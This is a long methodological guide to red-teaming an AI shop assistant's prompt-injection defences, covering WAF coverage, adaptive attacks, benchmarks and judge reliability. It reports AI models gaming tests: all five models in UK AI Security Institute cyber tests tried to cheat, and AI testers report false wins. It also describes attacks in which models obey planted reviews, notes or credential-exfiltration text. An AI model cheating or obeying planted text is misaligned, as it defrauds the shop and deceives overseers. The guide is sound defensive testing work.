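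A looser rule written by a language model blocked only 13 of the 50 comments but let in two of the ten attacks. The researchers also tried allowing full stops by hand, which let a short thank-you message through but still blocked a path traversal attack because it needed a slash. Each further character needs its own test because comments and attacks use much of the same punctuation.

Attackers can also corrupt the training traffic. A rule the system learned from clean traffic stopped all ten attacks on a username field. When attacks made up 0.5% of the training traffic, the learned rule let half the attacks through on average. With the researchers' filters against this kind of poisoning, the learned rules blocked every attack on the username and comment fields, but they also blocked all the legitimate comments in the test and 12 of 15 legitimate usernames.

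These were small tests on practice applications with no production traffic, so the exact rates won't apply to a shop, but the underlying problem will. It is probably worse for a chat box, where messages are longer and more varied. A rule about characters would also not stop a prompt injection written in plain words. The shop can use allow-rules for order numbers and page numbers, but it needs other defences for the chat.

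### AI-aware WAFs and the view from the network edge

Cloudflare and Akamai both sell WAF add-ons that look for attacks on language models. Cloudflare released its product to all Enterprise customers in March 2026. The product first identifies which addresses on a site lead to a model, partly from how slowly they respond. It then extracts the prompt from each request, checks it for prompt injection, personal data and unsafe topics, and attaches the results to the request. To block anything, the customer has to write a rule that uses those results. For example, a rule could block requests with injection scores below 20, which Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* treats as attacks.

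According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), the product needs enough valid traffic to recognise an AI address. An isolated copy of the assistant may receive too little, so the tester should check that Cloudflare has labelled the address before sending attacks. The tester should also use the application's real request format. If Cloudflare can't locate the prompt, it scans the whole request, and a customer's name in another field may trigger the personal data check. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* lists JSON as the only format the product scans. Websites usually send photos in a different format, so instructions hidden in a picture would probably go unchecked.

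In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps explain that the product's beta version limits each analysis to two seconds, after which Cloudflare uses only the checks that have finished. A test under heavy load would show whether the injection check still finishes in time.

For a trial, Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* recommends starting with rules that log prompts and their scores, then choosing thresholds and writing rules that block. The logging rules use three fixed conditions instead of thresholds, so the number of logged alarms won't match the number of later blocks. A team can better estimate the number of blocks by applying its planned thresholds to the logged scores. Neither log mode nor production mode logs replies.

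Akamai's product inspects both prompts and replies. According to Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, it can log a problem, alter the output or block the output. *Protect your AI apps*, also from Akamai, describes the product as still in limited availability. It can run at the edge of Akamai's network, or an application hosted elsewhere can call it through an interface.

A check can inspect only the data that passes through the point where it runs. At the edge, it can inspect the customer's message and the final reply, but not which tool the assistant called or whether the order belonged to the customer. A hostile product review crosses the edge only once, when the reviewer posts it through an ordinary form that isn't connected to a model. Weeks later, the assistant fetches the review from the shop's database, behind the WAF. The courier's tracking messages may never cross the edge. When a planted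 review gets past a defence that runs only at the edge, the tester should report a gap in coverage and leave it out of the detection rate, because the detector never received the attack.

A check between the application and the model is better placed, because the application has already added the documents by then. Zuplo's gateway calls Akamai's service there. The tester still has to confirm that the service scans those documents as well as the customer's question.

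Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose a Generative Application Firewall that would combine such checks under one set of policies. It has five layers. The network layer limits traffic, the access layer checks identities and permissions, and the syntactic layer checks for malformed or dangerous code. The semantic layer analyzes the meaning of a single message, and the context layer tracks a conversation across many messages. They expect the context layer to be the hardest to build because it often needs a second language model to process the history.

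They also want the firewall to check tool calls and clean tool outputs, but whether it can do so depends on where an organisation installs it. They allow for three positions: in front of the application, between the application and its model and tools, or beside each service. In front of the application, it would have the same blind spots as any WAF and could not intercept a tool call that never leaves the shop's servers.

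The proposal includes a rating of one to five stars, with one star for each layer that a product fully covers, but no measurements of a working system. A product could have all five layers and still miss most attacks. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend measuring precision, recall, false positives and delay, using attacks that develop over several messages as well as single prompts. A script that tests the context layer has to keep the same session throughout a conversation. If it opens a new session for every message, the layer has no history to use and will look useless.

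## Testing against an attacker who adapts

The test of the order assistant is static because its attacks stay the same however the guardrail responds. A real attacker whose message gets blocked will reword it and try again. An adaptive test imitates this by revising each attack based on how the defence responded.

Suppose a guardrail catches 190 of 200 fixed attacks, a detection rate of 95%. An attacker who finds one of the other ten can keep using it until somebody notices. A capable attacker can also start from the same list and improve on it, so with the same goals and access they should succeed at least as often as the list did. A good score on a fixed list is therefore an upper bound on how well the defence would do against that attacker. A bad score is enough to show that the defence is weak, because those attacks already work.

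Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

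### A ladder of tests

A team can start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones, pausing whenever it finds a failure it has to fix before continuing. The costs below are illustrative and assume 2p for each automated attempt, 5p when a second model writes the attacks, and £700 a day for a tester.

| Test | Cost for the order assistant | What it can show | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 300 attacks, about £6 | Whether known attacks work, and whether a change has made things worse | At the end of the list |
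| Automatic variations | Ten versions of each attack, about £60 | Whether the defence depends on exact wording, language or format | When new versions stop exposing new kinds of failure |
| Automated search with feedback | 60 goals, up to 50 attempts each, about £150 | How much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts | At a confirmed success on each goal, or at the attempt limit |
| Skilled people | Two testers for three days, £4,200 | Whether there are routes that nobody thought to include | At the agreed time limit |

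Automatic variations are still a static test if the software produces them without using the assistant's replies. Both these variations and searches are cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for AI agents, reports an average generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack.

A search that has found nothing for a while may be failing because the attacking model is weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which several models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. Three smaller Gemini models found no successful attack in 150 attempts per scenario, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself. A report on an automated search should therefore name the attacking model as well as the number of attempts.

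### Describing the attacker

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. Before testing, the team should write down what the simulated attacker knows about the defence, what feedback they get, how many attempts they have and how much they can spend.

It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the defence. Vendors publish customer lists, error messages can reveal a product's name, and anyone can download an open guardrail and practise attacking it privately. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test protocol in which the attacker knows the policy the defence enforces. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

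The feedback an attacker receives can range from the final reply alone, through the detector's scores, to the full internal workings of the model. This feedback measurably affects how often attacks succeed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave two automated attackers the same number of queries, and the one that could learn from its earlier attempts succeeded more often than the one that started from scratch each time. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when the attacker could read it. The test should give the attacker whatever feedback the shop's website gives a customer, including any score or explanation returned with a blocked message.

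The number of attempts and the budget depend on what the attacker stands to gain. A customer hoping for one undeserved refund might give up after 20 messages. A fraud ring might make several hundred attempts and spend £1,000, because it could use a working attack on many accounts. The team can test both profiles and report the results separately.

### How attempts add up

As with false alarms over a long task, if independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

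1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. Under the sample scope for the order assistant, the testing agent stops after 50 attempts at any one goal, so it would miss such a weakness about a third of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 2% average success rate could also mean that attacks on one goal in 50 always succeed and attacks on the other 49 never do, so further attempts would change nothing. If the attacker learns, though, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated a set of guardrails that cut the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8% to 6.6%. At 6.6%, 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 82% of the time. An adaptive attacker with up to 25 attempts always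 succeeded in the simulation, but the simulation assumed that guardrails weaken as attempts continue.

For these reasons, the team should measure the effect of repeated attempts and use the formula only for planning. A useful report gives the share of goals that the attacker achieved within 1, 10 and 50 attempts. If the attacker achieved 9 of 60 goals within 50 attempts, the success rate at 50 attempts is 15%, and its confidence interval is based on the 60 goals.

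The team then has to check whether an attacker could really make that many attempts. It can run the search on the isolated copy with rate limits and account bans switched off, then again with them on, and see when they stop the search. Suppose the shop suspends an account after ten flagged messages. An attempt that gets past the guardrail but doesn't produce the response the attacker wants raises no flag, so it may not count towards the ban. If opening a new account takes a minute and a free email address, the ban does little to slow the attacker.

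Account limits do even less against indirect injection. If an attacker plants one hostile review and the assistant reads it in 100 customers' conversations, the attacker has had 100 attempts without sending another message. Attackers can also practise on a simulation of the target. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, rehearse on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

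### What has changed since October 2025

The newest models resist attack much better than those of 2025, but strong automated attackers still succeed. In the main experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, 16 attacking agents tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The agents shared notes and had 320 attempts in total at each scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over all 320. The other six models each resisted in at most 10% of scenarios over all 320 attempts.

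The attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. If the chance of success on each attempt had stayed constant, we would expect about 26 successes within 320 attempts. We would expect a difference like this from an attacker that learns, but with only 100 scenarios it could also be due to chance.

The strongest attacker also carried what it learned from one scenario to the next. When it started with no stored strategies and couldn't save any, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could save and reuse strategies that had worked, that fell to 5%. A test script that deletes the attacker's saved strategies after every goal may therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

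Google switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures describe models without their usual protection. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless in themselves, so they gave fewer signs of an attack than a request to steal data would. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. That test used an older Gemini model and a different benchmark, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the outside defences help.

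Some developers report that their guardrails withstand adaptive attacks. *WARD* (2026), about a guardrail for agents that browse the web, reports near-perfect detection of attacks carrying extra text aimed at the guardrail, none of which had been in its training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that neither of two kinds of adaptive attack reliably defeated its input check. However, one kind only added known injection patterns to existing jailbreaks, which is closer to automatic variation than to a search. In both cases, the developers tested their own product. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so such results are stronger evidence when they come from an outsider with a reason to break the guardrail.

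Controls that don't depend on recognising an attack may do better. In the simulation from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, average harm under repeated attack was 6.69 on a scale of 0 to 10 with the guardrails, the same as with no defence. The paper's own design, which enforces fixed policies outside the model, reduced it to 0.23. In June 2026 it was still an open question whether such controls withstand strong attackers in practice, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

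### AgentRedBench: repetition and adaptation compared

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) separates what an attacker gains by repeating an attack from what they gain by revising it. In its 215 scenarios, an assistant works with business services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The user makes an ordinary request that leaves a detail unspecified, such as who should receive a summary, and the attacker plants text in the service's data to supply that detail to their own advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes each attack and gets up to five attempts, with comments from a judge after each failure.

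Without a guardrail, attacks at least partly succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was above 60% for each of the other six models. Attacks that asked the assistant to go beyond an explicit limit in the user's request, such as "update only the description", succeeded at most 2% of the time.

The high rates partly reflect how Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development. They acknowledge that this inflates the rates and put more weight on the ranking of the models. But the filter removed the scenarios that Haiku had resisted, which makes Haiku look worse relative to the other models and may account for some of the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet.

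To compare repetition with adaptation, they ran 96 of the scenarios against Haiku in three ways:

| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.2% |
| The same attack up to three times | 68.8% |
| Up to three attempts, revised after each failure | 77.1% |

Repeating the same attack raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of three would have succeeded 91% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Revising the attack between attempts added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21. The test is weak evidence that adaptation helped, though three attempts give an attacker little time to learn.

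Dingeto and Leeney also tested their own guardrail, AgentRedGuard, on scenarios where an attack had already succeeded. On three models, it cut the attack success rate from between 86% and 88% to about 11%. The guarded runs used the same attacks as the unguarded ones, so the attacker had no chance to respond to the guardrail. This makes it a static test on the ladder, and an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 11% of the time. The guardrail detected 99.2% of attacks by the models that had written its training data, but only 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks by two other models.

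### Measuring security as the cost of a break

A success rate doesn't show whether an attack is worth the attacker's money. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates what it costs to find an attack that works reliably. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

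The researchers tried these attacks on leading models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests from that area. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

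| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

The cost of a successful attack is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of attempts needed to judge each candidate attack, times the number of candidates tried before one succeeds. The figure varies widely with the exact definition of cost. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber area at $24, averaged over all the jailbreaks found. For an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable, Timm and colleagues estimate $206, or $954 without the cheap first screening. The models rank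 in the same order under each definition, so the ranking is more dependable than the dollar amounts.

The estimated minimum is the same for every model where the search found nothing, because it reflects how far FAR.AI searched. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's labour.

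Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that change in response to the target because they would have cost too much to run at that scale. The leaderboard is therefore a thorough but static test, and a model that withstood it might still fall to an adaptive attacker. It covers the safeguards that model developers build into their own services, but not guardrails that a customer buys separately. The shop could use the leaderboard to help choose a model, but not to find out whether a product review can trigger a refund.

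The shop can apply the same idea to its own assistant. It might define a reliable break as an attack that reveals another customer's order in at least 15 of 20 fresh conversations. To save money, testers would try each candidate attack four times and run the full 20 only if it worked at least twice. If a tester needs two days and £60 of model use to find a reliable break, the cost is £1,460. An attacker who gets £40 from each refund would recover that after 37 refunds. One campaign gives only a rough figure, since a lucky guess on the first morning would make the same defence look cheap to break.

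### People and automated attackers

On a selected set of scenarios in 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded in every scenario. The human result came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would have beaten the software.

By July 2026, automated attackers had overtaken humans in at least one setting. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on scenarios from a prompt injection competition held in late 2025, and it succeeded substantially more often than the human competitors had. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its main models. But an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human competitors with a single attempt per scenario and did better when it could query the target. Most teams can therefore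 automate attacks at the level of these competitors.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human red teaming may be close to its limit against the latest models, because attacks from public competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But this is also a static test, because it replays old attacks against new models. It doesn't show how well people would do if they could work on the new models directly.

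The competitions also gave everyone a scenario and a goal. In a real system, someone has to find those first, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may discover scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human testers tend to be specific to a field and draw on the testers' expertise, while those for automated agents tend to describe harm in general terms. Someone on the shop's support staff might know that refunds skip a check when the courier marks a parcel as lost. An automated attacker is unlikely to try this unless its instructions mention it.

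Manual testing is slow and expensive, and its coverage varies from one tester to the next. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) therefore favours combining it with automation. This can help considerably. In FAR.AI's tests against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations that the expert chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Expertise made the search far more efficient, but the expert's attacks mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones.

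Software can also give people ideas. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study with 11 participants, automated suggestions helped even when they were unrealistic. Participants who edited the suggestions more tended to be more successful, but the group was too small to show that the editing was the cause.

For the order assistant, the two testers could spend the first day exploring the system with someone from customer support and writing down goals. They could then run an automated search overnight for attacks that achieve those goals. Afterward, the testers would check each reported success, since automated attackers sometimes report false ones, and follow up on attempts that nearly worked.

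### Four open-source tools

garak, which Nvidia maintains, is a scanner that a tester runs from the command line. It sends a large library of known attacks to a model or application and checks the replies for signs of failure. This makes it most useful for the fixed list and for simple variations. Its library covers general weaknesses, so the shop would have to add its own goals.

PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for people who can write Python. It can transform attacks automatically, score the replies, and have one model attack another over many turns. It suits automated search and can support a human tester, but it takes more work to set up than a scanner.

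Promptfoo lets developers describe their application and its tests in a configuration file. It can generate attacks tailored to the application and compare results between versions, which is convenient for teams that already automate their software tests. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo, so a buyer comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's may want to confirm the result with a second tool.

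Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. The tester supplies the tasks, the attacker and the scoring rules. Inspect runs them, in an isolated environment if necessary, and keeps detailed logs. It can repeat each task many times, which helps when measuring how success varies with the number of attempts.

The team should connect whichever tool it uses to the assistant's own interface and record the versions of the tool, the attack library and the attacking model with every result. An update to any of them can change the attack success rate even if the shop's defences stay the same.

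## Confirming that an attack succeeded and finding which layer failed

An automated search might report 40 successful attacks on the order assistant. In one, the guardrail may have let through a hostile message that the model then ignored. In another, the shop may have paid out a refund. Before acting on the number, the team needs to know what happened in each attack and which defence should have stopped it.

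### Four outcomes to record separately

For each attempt, the team records whether the hostile text passed the filter, whether the model complied, whether a forbidden action or disclosure occurred, and whether someone received an alert in time to respond. The team needs to define "in time". For example, if the shop sends refunds to its bank at midnight, someone can still stop a refund after an alert at 23:00 but not after an alert the next morning.

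Suppose testers plant 200 attacks that ask for a refund. Thirty (15%) get past the guardrail, and the model obeys 12 (6%). A permission check refuses nine of those, so three refunds (1.5%) go through. Staff receive an alert in time to cancel two, which leaves one (0.5%). A report could truthfully give any of these percentages, but the attack success rate is 1.5% because the goal was a refund. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many comparisons of attack success rates set unlike measurements side by side. Comparing two suppliers who count at different stages would be an example.

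The chat reply doesn't reliably show whether an attack succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in an agent's data, describes a run in which GPT-4o-mini followed planted text, copied cloud credentials into a project file, and then resumed the user's task. A tester who read only the finished work might have missed the attack. A reply can also make a failed attack look successful, for example by confirming a refund when the model never called the refund tool.

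### One planted note, four results

Suppose an order doesn't qualify for a full refund, and testers add a delivery note to it telling the assistant to issue one. The table shows four possible runs.

| Run | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | The guardrail missed the note. | The model ignored it. No refund. |
| B | The guardrail missed the note, and the model requested the refund. | The permission check refused the request. No refund. |
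| C | The permission check had a fault and would have approved any refund. | The guardrail removed the note, so the model never asked for one. No refund. |
| D | No layer of the order assistant failed. | The guardrail removed the note and sent a copy to a staff queue. Another assistant, which summarises the queue and can issue refunds, obeyed it. |

The guardrail, the model and the permission check each fail in at least one of the first three runs, but the system still stops the attack each time. The fault in run C is the easiest to overlook because it only shows when the guardrail misses something. In run D every layer works as intended, but the shop still loses money because nobody had listed the staff queue as a channel.

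### Finding the layer responsible

The team gives every request an identifier and logs each layer's decision, score and threshold, and whether the application acted on the decision. The defence in *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark of planted instructions, applies controls at three points that are also good places to log: before the model reads its input, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns.

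Detailed logs can reveal undocumented layers. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) recorded 51 fields for each of 25,000 prompts sent through BARBICAN, their research group's gateway for screening AI agents' tool calls. The logs differed from the design documents in ten ways. For example, the documents left out a memory of 118 stored patterns that blocked 2,132 prompts outright.

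A log shows which layer stopped an attack, but not what would have happened without that layer. To find out, the team reruns the attack in the isolated copy with the layer switched off. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 5,000 attacks on a full set of defences, and 23 leaks in 5,000 with the output filter removed. The filter was needed, but only for a very small share of attacks.

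Switching off one layer at a time can hide an overlap. If the guardrail and the permission check would each stop the delivery note, removing either one changes nothing and both look useless, so the team should also try removing them together. Combining results from separate tests doesn't reliably predict how the layers will behave together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) estimated from individual tests that a set of seven safeguards would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled set refused 83%.

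A test that switches off a layer also needs to state how the system handles the prompts that layer would have judged. The BARBICAN gateway sends borderline prompts to a classifier, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off in three ways. When the gateway let those prompts continue, 674 decisions changed. When it left them unresolved, which usually means blocked, 135 changed. Under the gateway's own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as malicious, only 12 changed. Reporting one of these numbers without the method could make the classifier look important or pointless.

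The researchers then kept the classifier running but replaced its answer with "malicious" throughout one run and "harmless" throughout another. The decisions differed on only 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than one that always answered "malicious". A much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions in the same position, but it changed 1,015 when they moved it to an earlier stage. About 97% of the prompts that reached the original position were attacks, and the gateway's rules blocked nearly all of them whatever the classifier answered.

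This is one system, tested by the group that built it. In a simulated gateway made from public classifiers, where about half the borderline prompts were attacks, switching off the classifier had about as large an effect as forcing it to always return the same answer. Forcing the answer is still worth the two extra runs. If the shop's results are the same whether its guardrail always returns "block" or always returns "allow", the verdict isn't reaching the application, perhaps because someone left the guardrail in logging mode.

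### Choosing a judge

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The team should use an exact check where one exists. For leaks, it can check whether any of the dummy secrets in the isolated copy were exposed. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses similar markers, along with a matching control without one. For actions, the team can check whether the order system shows a completed refund. A logged tool call isn't enough, because the permission check may have refused it.

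Exact checks rarely report a false success, but they can miss a real one. A search for a dummy address finds nothing if the model describes the house without quoting the address. Some outcomes, such as whether the assistant promised a refund or insulted a customer, have no exact check, so the team needs a classifier, a language model or a person to judge them. Classifiers and language models have the same strengths and weaknesses when judging attacks as they do when used as guardrails. People are slow and also make mistakes.

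*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from models under attack. On sets balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. Agreement between judges did not guarantee a correct verdict, because on some topics they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The result is limited by the sample, since people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The models under attack were also fairly small open ones. The result is still relevant to a tester checking a list of reported successes, because that list is filtered in a similar way.

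False wins accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success on 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false win on 64% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even against a perfect defence. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate came last after the researchers corrected for false wins. That attack tries many variations and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. A search should therefore check each reported win and continue if it is false.

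Judges also differ in what they count as harm. In *MultiBreak* (2026), switching between two newly released judges changed the attack success rate by about 30% for two models. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the instructions in jailbreaks judged successful would work. On three of four benchmarks, it reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid. However, its method also accepted 42% of a set of answers that models had deliberately made wrong. Checking validity matters to the shop because an assistant that makes up another customer's address has broken its rules but disclosed nothing.

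Errors in the other direction make a defence look too strong. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the judging model declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second model found that 167 of those were successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. The judge also changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated, identical requests.

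Judges give better verdicts when the question is narrow and the evidence is good. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge that had the details of a known vulnerability agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the judge agreed closely with people on simple matters, such as whether a coding agent had read a forbidden file, but had much more trouble when it had to follow instructions through a long action log.

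Attackers can also target the LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 of the 863 works it screened and concluded that such judges have significant vulnerabilities. The text a judge reads can manipulate it, just as text can manipulate a guardrail model, so the judge's verdict should never be the only evidence of a serious outcome.

### Measuring the judge against people

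The team should have people label a sample of attempts, including both reported successes and reported failures, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge reports 40 successes in 3,000 attempts, and people confirm 28 of them. They also read 300 of the 2,960 reported failures and find three successes, or 1%, which suggests about 30 among all the reported failures. The estimated total is then 58, which is more than the judge's 40 and about twice the 28 found by checking only reported successes. The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the missed successes runs from about 10 to 86.

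Human labels need checking too. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person label 618 replies, most of which the automated judge had found difficult. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated judges had counted 402. When the person relabelled 124 replies later, 93% of the labels stayed the same. Using two independent labellers, as for the test sets, would be safer for any finding that leads to expensive work.

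### False wins at the Commonwealth Bank

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes how tests of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's own financial-services guardrails counted some failed attacks as successes. The bank uses an automated attacker that learns from the score of each attempt, so a wrong score distorts the test result and also trains the attacker incorrectly.

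Some apparent successes came from faults in the test setup. If a guardrail was unavailable or a check failed open, the attack would seem to have beaten it. The judge could also score a correct refusal as a successful attack, or return a score that the software couldn't read.

Other false wins came from missing or altered test data. To test a personal-data detector, the attacker had to include a particular value, such as a phone number. If it left the number out or changed a digit, the detector's failure to flag anything looked like a miss. An attack could also break a policy other than the one it targeted. In the paper's invented example, the attacker tries to get a cake recipe, but the reply gives out someone's contact details instead. The disclosure is a real problem, but the attack didn't achieve its goal.

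The bank's main safeguard is never to count an invalid run as a successful attack. If a reply is empty or its score is unreadable, the software gives the run the same score as a fully compliant reply, then excludes it from the attacker's training and tracks it separately. An attack without the required value earns no credit. For policy tests, the judge receives the targeted policy and its success criterion, and a rule rejects any break that belongs to an unrelated failure.

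A team should leave invalid runs out of the total when it reports a success rate. If 60 of 300 attempts hit an outage and 12 of the rest succeed, the rate is 12 in 240, or 5%, and the report should mention the 60 excluded attempts. If an attack gets a refund while the guardrail is down, the finding concerns the setting that controls how requests are handled during an outage. To learn whether the attack gets past the detector, the team has to repeat it with the guardrail running.

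These rules didn't remove every error. One of the researchers confirmed 274 cases in which the bank's regular judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted an attack as successful although it hadn't achieved its goal. Jev, a commercial model built for making decisions, rejected 223 of them (81%). It also rejected about a third of all the breaks Opus had logged, so general strictness may explain part of this result.

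Liu and colleagues also compared the alternatives with Opus's past verdicts. Jev matched 80% of them and another model, CLM-8B, matched 69%. A much smaller model, Laya, matched 53% before training on Opus's verdicts and 92% afterwards. These rates aren't directly comparable because the published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the cases Jev judged were breaks, compared with only about 21% of Laya's. On Laya's cases, a judge that never reported a break would have matched Opus about 79% of the time. High agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since a model trained on Opus's verdicts can reproduce Opus's mistakes.

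Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. All the verdicts come from one financial-services setting, and a single person reviewed the 274 cases. The researchers selected those cases because Opus's explanations suggested a mismatch with the goal, so the number doesn't show how common such errors are. They didn't test whether Jev recognises real violations of the targeted policy, or what would happen if it replaced Opus during the attacker's training.

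One easy check on a judge model is to compare its explanation with its verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was often inconsistent with the score it returned on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, and used a different model for that benchmark.

### False reports from AI testers

AI models also look for ordinary vulnerabilities in code, and they report many that don't exist. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the company's Deception Benchmark, which measures this problem. All of the benchmark's code samples look dangerous, but about half are safe because of a fix in the code or a protection around it. When AWS simply asked 12 models to classify the samples, the models missed at most about 5% of the real vulnerabilities but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples.

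Asking the models for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw reduced their false alarm rates to between 10% and 64%, but they then missed between 7% and 44% of real vulnerabilities. No model kept both error rates below 10%. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall accuracy, at 79%, but still flagged a quarter of the safe code.

These rates are probably higher than on ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that models classified easily. The models also had one attempt and no tools, whereas a tester attacking the shop's isolated copy can run the exploit and see whether it works. A claimed vulnerability that nobody has reproduced should stay on a separate list. The models did especially badly when something outside the code, such as a network rule, blocked the attack. A vulnerability reported in such a case may still be a real weakness in one layer, as in run C of the delivery-note example,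 but it isn't evidence that the whole system failed.

An AI tester may also cheat to reach its goal. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. Evidence that an attack succeeded should therefore come from logs and databases that the testing agent can't edit.

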